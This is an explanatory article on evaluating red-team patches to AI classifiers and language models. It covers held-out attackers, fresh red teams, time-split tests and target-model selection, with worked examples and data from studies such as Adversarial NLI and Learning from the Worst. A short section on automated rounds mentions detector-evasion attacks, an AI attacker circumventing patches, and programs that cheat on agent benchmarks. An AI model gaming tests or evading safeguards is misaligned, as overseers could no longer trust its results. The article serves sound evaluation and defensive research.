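# Held-out attackers and fresh red teams: testing whether fixing found errors also removes errors nobody found

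## The question, and the ways to test a patch

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, usually on its developer's behalf, to find inputs on which it fails. The attackers may be employees, outside experts, crowdworkers or programs. They record the inputs that caused failures, and the developer then changes the system so that those inputs stop causing them. Such a change, called a *patch*, may involve retraining the model on the recorded inputs, adding a filter that blocks similar ones, or moving the threshold at which an existing filter blocks. A *found error* is an input on which someone has shown that the model fails. The *residual errors* are those still in the patched model, whether or not anyone has found them.

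Checking that a patch works on the errors already found is easy, but finding out what it did to the errors nobody had found is harder. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot on two hundred jailbreaks (prompts that get it to answer requests it is meant to refuse). The retraining might change how the model handles such requests in general, or only how it handles those two hundred prompts. Both outcomes look the same on those prompts, so the developer has to test on something else, and choosing what to test on is most of the difficulty.

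### Why confidence scores miss some errors

Most classifiers output a confidence score with each label, and one can extract something similar from a language model. If most errors came with low scores, people could find them by checking the low-scoring outputs, without the expense of attackers. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes an example in which a person checks a photograph when the model is uncertain whether it shows a cat, and nobody checks it when the model is certain. Researchers call the errors that such checking can find *known unknowns*, and they call inputs on which the model is wrong with high confidence *unknown unknowns*.

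Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, explain how a model comes to make such errors. Suppose all the dogs in the training photographs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes, so a model can learn to go by colour and ignore whiskers and nose shape. Given a white dog, it outputs "cat" with high confidence, because the confidence score measures how clearly the picture falls on one side of the learned rule, not whether the rule is right. Setting aside some of the original photographs as a test set wouldn't reveal the error, since none of them show white dogs.

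Language models make confident errors too, even on questions they can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then put the same questions in slightly different prompts, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (a word or piece of a word), the gap between the two most probable tokens, and how much the answer's meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

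The high-certainty errors are probably not all noise. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors a Llama model made on trivia questions under two different prompts. Of the questions in either set, 27% were in both, compared with about 4% for randomly drawn sets of wrong answers of the same size. The models in this experiment were small by current standards (7 to 27 billion parameters) and the task was short factual questions, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems. But a developer who inspects only the uncertain outputs will miss some errors, and can't tell from the scores how many.

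### Paying people to find them

*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes an early scheme for finding confident errors. It considers a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can keep their advertisements away from it. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain any. In a random sample of 20,000 pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and a classifier that is right on 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it would miss one of them. Someone checking the whole sample would find that miss and about 1,000 false alarms. The firm would not normally learn of the miss later, as a bank does when a customer reports card fraud.

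The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and paid them to submit addresses of web pages that the classifier would get wrong. At first, workers had to wait minutes or hours for human judges to rule on a submission, and couldn't tell whether they were doing well. When the researchers began showing the classifier's verdict instantly, workers went for the easy errors, harmless pages that the classifier flagged as offensive. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, with one half only for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless.

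They also changed the payment rule. A worker earned 1 cent for the base task and up to 50 cents for an error, in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. This directs workers toward unknown unknowns, because with a flat bonus they would do best by collecting borderline cases.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the workers' results with the usual quality check, in which people inspect a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For hate speech, the check found errors in 9% of inspected pages, versus 27% of the pages workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence.

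The 27% and the 9% aren't quite comparable. Workers could see the classifier's output before submitting a page, so they presumably discarded many pages that it classified correctly, and those pages aren't in the denominator. The quarter at full confidence seems more informative, because checking low-confidence outputs would not have found those pages.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a new classifier only on the pages that workers had found. It did well on other pages the workers had found, which suggests that these errors reflected systematic gaps rather than isolated oddities. But it did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on the sampled errors did poorly on the workers' errors. This wasn't a test of a patch, because neither classifier was a patched version of the original, and the researchers left open how best to repair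 that one. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that patching with errors from one source will fix errors from another.

In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science about a later version of the work, Ipeirotis cited a "closed world" assumption to explain why paid strangers could find what the firm's own test data did not contain. A model and most of the metrics used to judge it are based on the data at hand as if it were complete, while a person can think of examples that are missing from it. But attackers who keep thinking of the same kind of missing example will not test other kinds.

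### Kinds of test

The simplest check on a patch is a *replay test*, which runs the patched model on the same attacks that the developer used to make the patch. This test can show that the patch failed even on its own examples, but passing it shows very little, because a model can stop failing on two hundred prompts without changing how it responds to a new one.

A more informative test needs attacks that played no part in making the patch. One source is a *held-out attacker*, a person or program whose attacks the developer uses only for testing. Another is a *fresh red team*, a group of attackers who took no part in finding the errors that the developer patched. A member of the group that found the original errors can still serve as a held-out attacker if the developer kept all of that person's attacks out of the patch, though he or she may well share the group's habits. Once the developer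 patches the errors that a fresh red team found, that team is no longer fresh for testing the next version.

A third way is a *time-split test*, in which the developer patches with errors found up to some date and tests on errors found later. The dividing line is often a *round*, one cycle of attacking a model, collecting its errors and retraining it. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a public platform of the same name for work in rounds, and cites the Beat the Machine researchers among its forerunners. On the platform, people write examples meant to fool a current language model, other people verify that the examples are fair, and researchers use the results to evaluate models and to train stronger ones for the next round.

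The usual measure for all of these tests is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, on which the attacker succeeds. The two versions can differ a great deal, because an attacker who fails nineteen times and then succeeds has a rate of 5% per attempt and 100% per goal. Another measure is *attack effort*, the hours, attempts, queries or computing power needed per successful attack. Kiela and colleagues mention a question-answering case in which people needed more time to produce each valid adversarial example as the models they faced got stronger. Effort remains informative even when a persistent attacker nearly always succeeds eventually.

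Both kinds of count also weight every success equally. A *universal jailbreak* is one method that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it is meant to refuse. In a log of found errors, it could take up one line, the same as a prompt that works for only one question.

### A worked example with two regions

The white dogs in the earlier example are a region of inputs that fail for the same reason, and such regions appear to be common. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, report that a 2015 article by the Beat the Machine researchers found many high-confidence mistakes clustered in blind spots. They also point out that if every error found earns the same reward, the best strategy is to find one blind spot and stay there. When they ran a search program with that reward on photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first errors it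 returned were near-duplicate pictures of tabby cats near a cage. People paid for each success have the same incentive.

Suppose a model's errors fall into two regions, A and B. In ordinary use, A causes 60 failures per 10,000 uses and B causes 40. An attacker's probe aimed at either region succeeds 20% of the time. The original red team discovered A early and aims 95% of its probes there. The developer patches the model using the errors this team found. The patch removes A entirely, but in B it fixes only the few exact inputs the team recorded.

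The old team then tests the patched model once, and so does a fresh team that splits its probes evenly between the two regions. We assume that both teams keep to their habits.

| Measure | Before the patch | After the patch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 uses | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Old team's success rate per probe | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| Fresh team's success rate per probe | 20% | 10% | 50% |
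| Replay of the recorded attacks | all succeed | none succeed | 100% |

The old team now succeeds only on B, where 20% of probes work. It sends 5% of its probes there, so its overall success rate is 1%. The fresh team sends half its probes to B, so its rate is 10%. Failures in actual use fell by 60%, so the old team's result overstates the gain and the fresh team's understates it. The replay test makes the model look fully fixed.

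The results differ even more when measured as attack effort. The old team goes from needing an average of 5 probes per failure to needing 100, a factor of twenty, while the fresh team goes from 5 to 10. Ordinary users go from one failure per 100 uses to one per 250. The old team's result is also fragile, because at a 1% success rate, a team that stops after 100 probes has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

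It's worth seeing where these numbers come from. Let $p$ be the chance that a probe succeeds and $q$ the share of a team's probes aimed at A. Before the patch the team's success rate is $p$, and afterwards it is $(1-q)p$, so the proportional reduction is

$$\frac{p-(1-q)p}{p} = q.$$

The improvement a team measures is the share of its probes that it aims at A, so it depends on the team. The reduction in failures in actual use is the share of failures that A was causing, here 0.6. The two agree only if the team happens to spread its probes the way failures are spread in use. A team of newcomers has no particular reason to do that, but it is more likely to look in B at all.

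The example is deliberately simple. A real team would notice that A had stopped working and move on, and an old team that moved entirely to B would be back at 20%. Real patches also weaken regions more often than they delete them, and there are more than two regions, some of which neither team has visited. (Estimating how many errors remain in places where nobody has looked is a separate problem, with its own methods.)

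### What a good answer needs

A success rate on the patched model means little by itself. Suppose the fresh team in the example were more skilled and succeeded with 40% of its probes in either region of the unpatched model. After the patch its rate would be 20%, the same rate the old team recorded before the patch, and a developer comparing those two numbers would conclude that the patch had done nothing. The developer can avoid this mistake by having the fresh team attack both versions with the same time and tools, preferably without telling the team which is which. The developer would then see a fall from 40% to 20%.

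Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack success rates often fail at this point. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, like a survival rate in a clinical trial. Comparing two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival without it would not show that the drug works, however many patients took part. They define the quantity that an attack success rate estimates by a criterion for success, a distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Two rates can be compared only if their underlying quantities can be, and if the procedure behind each rate measures its quantity accurately. An automated judge that misclassifies answers can make the rates inaccurate even when the underlying quantities are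 comparable.

Specifying the distribution of goals means stating which errors matter, and how much the patch helped in the two-region example depends on that choice. If the concern is ordinary users stumbling on failures, the patch cut those failures by 60%. It did not slow an attacker who needs one success and already knows about B, because that attacker still needs five probes on average. And if the failures in A were rude replies while those in B were working instructions for a weapon, the patch removed most of the failures but almost none of the danger.

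## Offensive-language classifiers attacked in repeated rounds

Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, put offensive-language classifiers through repeated rounds of human-written attacks and retraining. The classifiers were small even for their day, so their scores shouldn't be applied to current systems. But both studies published scores for old and new models on the same attacks, so readers can check how much of the apparent improvement came from the retraining.

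### Crowdworkers against a Facebook classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues started with a classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, and trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers themselves considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers could earn up to five points a round. They had two tries for each point and saw the classifier's verdict after each try.

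After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on 80% of them and set aside 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They ran three such rounds, each time adding the new messages to the old ones. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

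For comparison, the researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, and trained models on those. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged messages that are offensive (precision) with the share of offensive messages that the model flags (recall). A0 is the original classifier, A1 to A3 are the versions after each round, and S3 is the model trained on all 3,000 comparison messages.

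| Test messages | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The zeros result from how the researchers selected the attacks. In round 3, they kept only messages that had fooled A2, so A2 scores zero on them, while its predecessor A1 could catch some and scores 32.1. The gap doesn't mean that the second patch made the classifier worse. This distortion, called *target-model selection*, also inflates the apparent gain from the third patch, from 0 to 59.9, since almost any retrained classifier would catch at least a few messages that its predecessor missed. A3 had also trained on other messages from the same round, so 59.9 doesn't measure how well it handles new tactics.

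A fairer comparison uses models that were not targets in round 3. A1 had trained on the first batch of attacks, and S1 (not in the table) on the same number of ordinary messages. On round 3 attacks, A1 scores 32.1 and S1 scores 12.3. S3, with three times as much ordinary data as S1, reaches only 13.7. Training on the first batch of attacks therefore helped against attacks written two rounds later, though 32.1 is a poor score and the test contains only 100 offensive messages.

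In the paper's appendix, Dinan and colleagues report how often each combination of verdicts occurred in rounds 2 and 3, when every message went to both the original classifier and the latest one. Adding up those shares gives the rate at which each classifier let messages through, including messages that failed to earn a point.

| Round | Missed by the original | Missed by the latest version |
|---|---|---|
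| 1 | 74.3% | (same classifier) |
| 2 | 75.8% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 19.1% |

This is close to having one team attack both versions. The messages did not get easier for the original classifier to catch, so lazier or less able workers can't explain the falling scores. The patches made a large difference on the kinds of message these workers wrote.

Some of that difference may have come from classifiers flagging more messages overall. Workers only looked for offensive messages marked as safe, so a classifier that raised more false alarms would also have been harder to fool. On the Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85% for A0 to 71% for A3, while recall rose from 82% to 86%.

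In a new task, workers read part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply, again trying to get past A0 and A3, neither of which took the conversation into account. One reply told a person who liked reading that menus didn't count. The average score rose to 2.89, although A3 had been patched more than any earlier classifier. No number of single-message rounds could have revealed these errors.

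### Trained annotators against hate-speech models

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used trained annotators instead of a crowd. They hired twenty people, ten for twelve weeks and ten for the final four, and ran four rounds of about 10,000 entries each on Dynabench. The first model, M1, was trained on 468,928 entries from eleven existing datasets. Later models were also trained on entries from the earlier rounds: M2 on round 1, M3 on rounds 1 and 2, and M4 on rounds 1 to 3.

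Annotators could submit hateful entries they hoped the model would miss, or harmless ones they hoped it would flag. In round 1 they worked without direction. In round 2 they had a list of constructions known to confuse such models, such as hateful statements made of positive words. In round 4 they visited hateful forums for ideas. From round 2 on, they also made small edits to entries to flip the correct label.

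| | Round 1 (M1) | Round 2 (M2) | Round 3 (M3) | Round 4 (M4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries that fooled the model | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries that did | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Harmless entries that did | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |

(An earlier version of the paper gives overall rates of 72.1% for the first round and 35.8% for the last.)

The overall rate halves, but the second row shows that the share of hateful entries that got through did not fall after round 2. All of the improvement after that round came from fewer false alarms, so the value of the later rounds depends on whether one cares more about missed hate speech or wrongly flagged posts.

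The researchers also ran every model on a test set from every round. They kept both the entries that had fooled the model under attack and those that had failed to, so no score is zero by design. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| M2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
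| M3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| M4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Testing a model on the round it was patched with can be misleading, as the step from M1 to M2 shows. Retraining on round 1 raised the score on other round 1 entries by 45 points, but it didn't change the score on round 4 entries and lowered it by 3 points on round 3 entries. The second patch raised the score by about 14 points on both round 3 and round 4, neither of which M3 had trained on. The third raised it by about 1 point on round 4, which is roughly the variation between training runs, although M4 was at a disadvantage there because annotators had written those entries against it.

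Round 2 may have helped so much more than round 1 because its list of difficult constructions covered more kinds of error. But round 2 also introduced edited pairs, which later rounds also contained, so some of the gain could come from M3 learning to handle that format. That would help on these test sets but less so elsewhere.

### Attackers who learn, and attackers who repeat themselves

Vidgen and colleagues warn that their falling error rate may understate the improvement. Their annotators became more skilled and adjusted their entries to the model's feedback, so M4 was tested on harder content than M1. Even a flat error rate could therefore mean that the model was improving.

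To make this precise, write $e(m,t)$ for the share of round $t$ entries that fool model $m$. The published fall from round 1 to round 4 is $e(M_1,1)-e(M_4,4)$, which equals

$$\big[e(M_1,4)-e(M_4,4)\big]-\big[e(M_1,4)-e(M_1,1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference between the old and new models on the same attacks. The second is how much better the attackers became at fooling the old model. If they improved, the second bracket is positive and the published fall understates the difference between the models. In the Facebook figures, with A0 as the old model and A2 as the new one, the published fall from round 1 to round 3 is 55 points, which is the 64-point difference on the same attacks minus the attackers' 9-point improvement.

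It's less clear that the hate-speech annotators' entries got harder in this sense. Vidgen and colleagues cite lower scores on later test sets for all models, but only M2, M3 and M4 show that pattern, and they had trained on some of the earlier rounds. M1 had trained on none of them, and it scored higher on rounds 2 to 4 than on round 1. Its round 1 score is low because annotators wrote those entries to fool it, but its scores don't decline steadily after round 1 either. M1's scores alone are weak evidence of growing difficulty, though the later entries may have been harder in ways that would only affect a better model's score.

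The formula also leaves out the problem from the two-region example, which has the opposite effect. Running both models on the same attacks corrects for changes in the annotators' skill, but not for their habit of reusing the same kinds of attack. If they keep to familiar ways of disguising a slur, the new model can do much better than the old one on the latest entries even though an untried disguise still works as well as before.

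A follow-up study, *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), found such a gap. The researchers started with a newer model trained on all four rounds and told ten annotators to use at least one emoji in every entry. The error rate rose by 35 points to over 60%, higher than in round 1 of the original study. The model's F1 was 0.85 on text but 0.49 on the emoji entries. After the researchers retrained it with about 2,000 emoji examples, its F1 on emoji entries rose to 0.77 and the error rate fell by 24 points. The next patch lowered the error rate by only 1 more point. Kirk and colleagues note that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing simplistic examples, so this second plateau is also hard to interpret.

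Vidgen and colleagues had one outside check, a suite of 3,728 short statements called HateCheck, which other researchers had largely designed from earlier literature and interviews with campaigners. Accuracy on it rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. However, the list given to annotators in round 2 covered many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. The researchers also caution that a high score rules out only the weaknesses HateCheck tests.

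A fresh red team, untrained in the regular annotators' tricks, could have attacked both M1 and M4 to help show whether the patches also worked against other attacks. Its members would probably have fooled both models less often than the regular annotators did, but the comparison depends only on how their success rate changed between the models. A large drop from M1 to M4 would have meant that the patches worked against more than the regular annotators' tricks, while a small drop would have meant that most of the improvement was limited to those tricks.

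The study partly followed this design, since half of the annotators joined only for the last four weeks. But they received the same training and guidance as the others, and the published error rates don't separate their entries from everyone else's. Reserving some annotators' entries for testing would have been an easier partial remedy, but with either approach, annotators might still not have thought to use emoji.

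### Changing the help that annotators get

One way to break attackers' habits is to change the resources they are given. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) did this in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* while building GAHD, a German hate-speech dataset of about 11,000 examples. They ran four rounds, mostly with the same seven annotators, who had 30 hours each.

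In the first round, annotators invented their own examples. In the second, they checked machine-translated English entries from Vidgen and colleagues that had fooled the German model, and could write new examples inspired by them. In the third, the researchers ran the model on a million newspaper sentences and gave annotators the ones it flagged as hate speech, nearly all of which were false alarms. In the fourth, two more people joined, and the annotators edited difficult examples from earlier rounds to flip their label.

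The methods found very different errors. Hate speech made up 74% of the second round's examples and 1.5% of the third's. To measure each round's contribution, Goldzycher and colleagues trained the starting model with 800 examples from a single round, or with 800 drawn from all four, and tested it on the German version of HateCheck. The table gives the starting accuracy and the change in percentage points.

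| HateCheck statements | Start | Own ideas | Translations | News | Edits | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, naming a protected group | 36% | +46 | −31 | +45 | +58 | +55 |
| Hateful, with spaces between letters | 48% | −16 | +40 | −20 | −19 | −3 |
| Direct threats | 94% | −8 | +6 | −27 | −38 | −7 |
| Whole suite | 77% | +3 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +10 |

Each single-round patch repaired some errors and created others. For example, after training on the edited examples, the model stopped flagging many neutral mentions of minorities but missed over a third more of the direct threats. A test made only of harmless sentences would have shown the improvement but not the additional missed threats.

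Part of this is probably a general shift toward flagging more or less, depending on how much of the added data was hateful. But that doesn't explain the advantage of mixing, because the first round had nearly the same balance of hateful and harmless examples as the mixed set and gained 3 points, compared with 10 for the mixed set. Variety in how people found the errors also seems to have mattered.

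GAHD's error rates would have been a poor guide to the model's improvement. Annotators fooled the model with 41% of their entries in the first round and 38% of their edited examples in the fourth, while its macro F1 on HateCheck rose by nearly 20 points over the same rounds.

### Automated rounds since 2025

Recent published work in this area seems to have moved away from human attackers. *YourBench* (2025), a paper on automatic test generation, calls Dynabench-style human curation "expensive and slow to scale". In *HateBench* (2025), programs rewrote hateful messages until detectors no longer flagged them, usually with more than 100 queries per message. The detectors showed limited resistance. A follow-up, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), found that newer detectors were still vulnerable to attackers who could build or steal a copy of the detector to practise on.

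The recent work closest to the round-by-round design comes from other fields. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes one program that looks for ways to cheat on tests of AI agents and another that repairs the tests. A stronger attacker that played no part in the repairs then tries to cheat on the repaired tests. Only the first attacker can read the scoring code, so the experiment shows whether this extra information during repair can make up for using a weaker attacker. The paper reports that it can.

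*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) kept the same AI attacker throughout. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed a program's source code, whereas the Facebook crowdworkers' scores fell. In one round that the researchers examined, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The researchers caution that the rounds are one adaptive sequence rather than 117 independent trials, because the agents carried on from one round to the next. A new attacker that hadn't read the earlier patches might have won less often.

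## Adversarial NLI: annotators kept out of the training data

In both offensive-language studies, the same pool of people wrote the training and test examples, so a retrained model could have done well partly by learning how those people write. Nie, Williams and colleagues guarded against this in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) by reserving some annotators for the test set. They also published scores for several models on every round of their dataset, usually called ANLI. Readers can therefore test the same patches both on examples by annotators excluded from the model's training data and on later rounds.

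### The task and the three rounds

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a short passage, the context. The label is *entailment* if the context makes the hypothesis definitely correct, *contradiction* if the context makes it definitely incorrect, and *neutral* otherwise. In one ANLI example, the context explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. An annotator wrote the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The hypothesis contradicts the context, but the model labeled it an entailment.

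Mechanical Turk workers each received a context and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. They saw the model's probabilities after each try and continued until it made an error or they ran out of tries. Two other workers then checked each apparent error, and a third decided if those two disagreed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
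| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies |
| ANLI data in its training | none | round 1 | rounds 1 and 2 |
| Contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
| Tries per context | up to 5 | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| New training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

RoBERTa has the same general design as BERT but is a stronger model. The researchers trained several copies from different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The training sets include hypotheses that the model got right, but the test sets contain only verified errors.

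In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of hypotheses, but verifiers confirmed an error on only 18.3%. In round 2, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%. So 38% of the apparent errors were unconfirmed in round 1, and about half in round 2. As a model improves, mislabeled examples can make up more of its apparent failures, and an unchecked count would then understate the improvement.

### Why reserve annotators

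Nie and colleagues were responding to Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019). *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* studied three datasets in which a small group of workers had written most of the examples. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to guess who had written an example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz dataset, it recognized the five most prolific writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. A model that can recognize a writer can also learn which of that writer's phrases tend to go with which answer.

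Geva and colleagues then re-split each dataset so that the test annotators had written none of the training examples, and compared the results with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz dataset, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five held-out groups of less prolific annotators. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, a large NLI dataset, accuracy fell for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and up to 5 on MNLI.

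Some annotators may write harder examples than others. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping the set's size constant. If the examples were only harder, adding a few of them to training should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the two quiz datasets but barely changed on MNLI, where no single worker had written more than a tenth of the examples. MNLI and ANLI involve the same task, so this was some reason to expect a small gap in ANLI too.

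### The gap between seen and unseen annotators

Nie and colleagues call the reserved annotators "exclusive". These annotators are held-out attackers because their examples appear only in the test set. The table gives BERT's accuracy after the researchers added each round to its training data. The three labels are equally common in the test set, so guessing would score 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Whole test set | Exclusive annotators |
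|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard datasets only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| With round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| With all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 50.5 | 46.3 |

The gap between the last two columns grows from zero to 4.2 points. Nie and colleagues describe the differences as negligible and conclude that their models don't rely too much on annotators' writing styles.

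The true gap between seen and unseen annotators is wider, because the whole test set includes the exclusive examples. Let $w$ be the exclusive annotators' share of the test set, $A$ the accuracy on the whole set and $E$ the accuracy on their examples. The accuracy on everyone else's examples is $(A-wE)/(1-w)$, so the gap between the two groups is

$$\frac{A-wE}{1-w}-E=\frac{A-E}{1-w}.$$

Nie and colleagues don't report $w$. If the exclusive annotators wrote a quarter of the test set, the final gap is 5.6 points, and if they wrote half, it is 8.4. In the second case the sampling error would be about 2 points, or somewhat more because examples by the same writer resemble one another.

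Before BERT trained on any ANLI data, it scored 19.8% on the whole set and 19.9% on the exclusive subset, so there is no sign that the exclusive annotators wrote harder examples. The subset might still contain a different mix of rounds, but the table allows a partial check. BERT started at exactly zero on round 1 and at about 29% on each of the other rounds, so its starting accuracy on any mix is about 29% times the share that doesn't come from round 1. Round 1 therefore probably makes up about 31% of both sets, assuming that the exclusive annotators' examples from later rounds were about as hard for BERT as everyone else's.

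These scores don't show how the remaining 69% divides between rounds 2 and 3. That hardly matters for the fully trained model, because its scores on the two rounds were close (49.0 on round 2 and 46.1 on round 3). Even if the exclusive subset had no round 2 examples, the model's expected score on it would be about 49.6, which explains only 0.9 of the 4.2 points. The smaller gaps in the two middle rows are weaker evidence, since a different mix of rounds could explain them entirely.

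The final gap also appears in the other models trained on all three rounds. A second BERT, a RoBERTa and an XLNet scored 3.1 to 5.1 points lower on the exclusive subset than on the whole test set. Calling the gap "negligible" therefore seems too strong. Still, most of the improvement carried over to the exclusive annotators, whose examples were kept out of training. BERT gained 26.4 points on their examples. Its gain on everyone else's would be about 35 points if the exclusive annotators wrote half the test set, or about 32 if they wrote a quarter.

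### Habits that all annotators share

Keeping some annotators out of the training data removes the effect of individual styles, but not the effect of habits that annotators share. The exclusive annotators had the same task as the other writers and got the same kind of feedback from the model. If most people write contradictions by adding "not" or "never", a model can learn this pattern from one group and use it on examples from another.

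Nie and colleagues tested for such cues by training RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, without the context needed to do the task as intended. Trained on hypotheses from two standard datasets, it scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. Adding hypotheses from ANLI and another dataset to the training data raised the scores to 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Those gains of 11 to 17 points must come from the wording of the hypotheses or from general knowledge.

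A normal RoBERTa with the same training data scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on rounds 1, 2 and 3, so reading the context added only about 2 points on the last two. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets are very difficult. They are difficult partly because the writers tailored them to RoBERTa. XLNet, which nobody attacked, reached 50.7% and 48.3% on the same two rounds. Even so, if a model's score rises on these rounds, that is weak evidence that it has become better at comparing a hypothesis with its context.

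The paper also reports scores on stress tests that other researchers, not ANLI's annotators, had built by rule. Each test targets one known weakness of NLI models. Nie and colleagues first tuned every model on a sample from each test. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy from 62% to 81% on numerical reasoning and by 4 to 5 points on antonyms. Its accuracy changed by less than a point on negation, word overlap, sentence length and spelling errors.

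This resembles the two-region example, in which a patch fixes the region that attackers concentrated on. When Nie and colleagues classified a sample of examples by type, numerical reasoning appeared in 38% from round 1 and 32% from round 2. They also list negation and word overlap among the tests where ANLI seemed especially useful, but the RoBERTa comparison doesn't support that.

### Testing on rounds that came later

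The table of BERT's scores also contains a time-split test. Training on round 1 raised BERT's accuracy on round 3 from 28.8% to 29.3%, which is well within sampling error for 1,200 examples. Adding round 2 raised it to 33.4%, the same as guessing. Adding other examples from round 3 raised it to 46.1%.

The rise to 33.4% is probably real, but it's hard to say what BERT learned. BERT began below chance because writers had chosen the round 3 examples to fool RoBERTa, and the two models share many errors. A model can rise from below chance to chance by no longer making certain errors, without learning to find the right answer. Random guesses on those examples would have raised BERT's score by about as much.

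Round 3 also introduced new kinds of text, and only 200 of its 1,200 test examples come from Wikipedia. Poor transfer from the earlier rounds might therefore reflect unfamiliar subject matter more than new tactics. But transfer from round 1 to round 2 was also poor, with no such change in the text. Training on round 1 raised BERT's score on round 2 by 3.7 points, to just below chance, while adding round 2's own, larger training set raised it by another 12.6 points.

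The two kinds of held-out test give very different results for the same patches. Adding rounds 1 and 2 to BERT's training data raised its score by 23 points on examples by unseen annotators, but by under 5 points on round 3. Most of the unseen annotators' examples came from rounds that BERT had trained on, so new people were attacking the same models with similar material. A developer who expects attackers to adapt to each new version should give more weight to the result on the later round. Three rounds are too few to show whether transfer to later rounds improves as patches accumulate, but a later study examined this question with twenty.

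### Why the attacked model's score is misleading

RoBERTa's results on round 3 look even worse than BERT's. RoBERTa scored 22.4% without any ANLI data, 22.0% after training on round 1 and 20.4% after training on rounds 1 and 2. Someone reading these numbers as a time-split test would conclude that the patches had no effect or made the model worse.

That conclusion would be wrong because of target-model selection, which also produced the zeros in the Facebook classifier's scores. The 20.4% belongs to the version that writers attacked in round 3. If its earlier training had taught it to handle some type of trick, the writers' failed attempts at that trick never entered the test set, so the examples that would have shown the benefit are missing. (The score isn't zero because each writer faced one copy of RoBERTa at a time, and another copy could get the same example right.)

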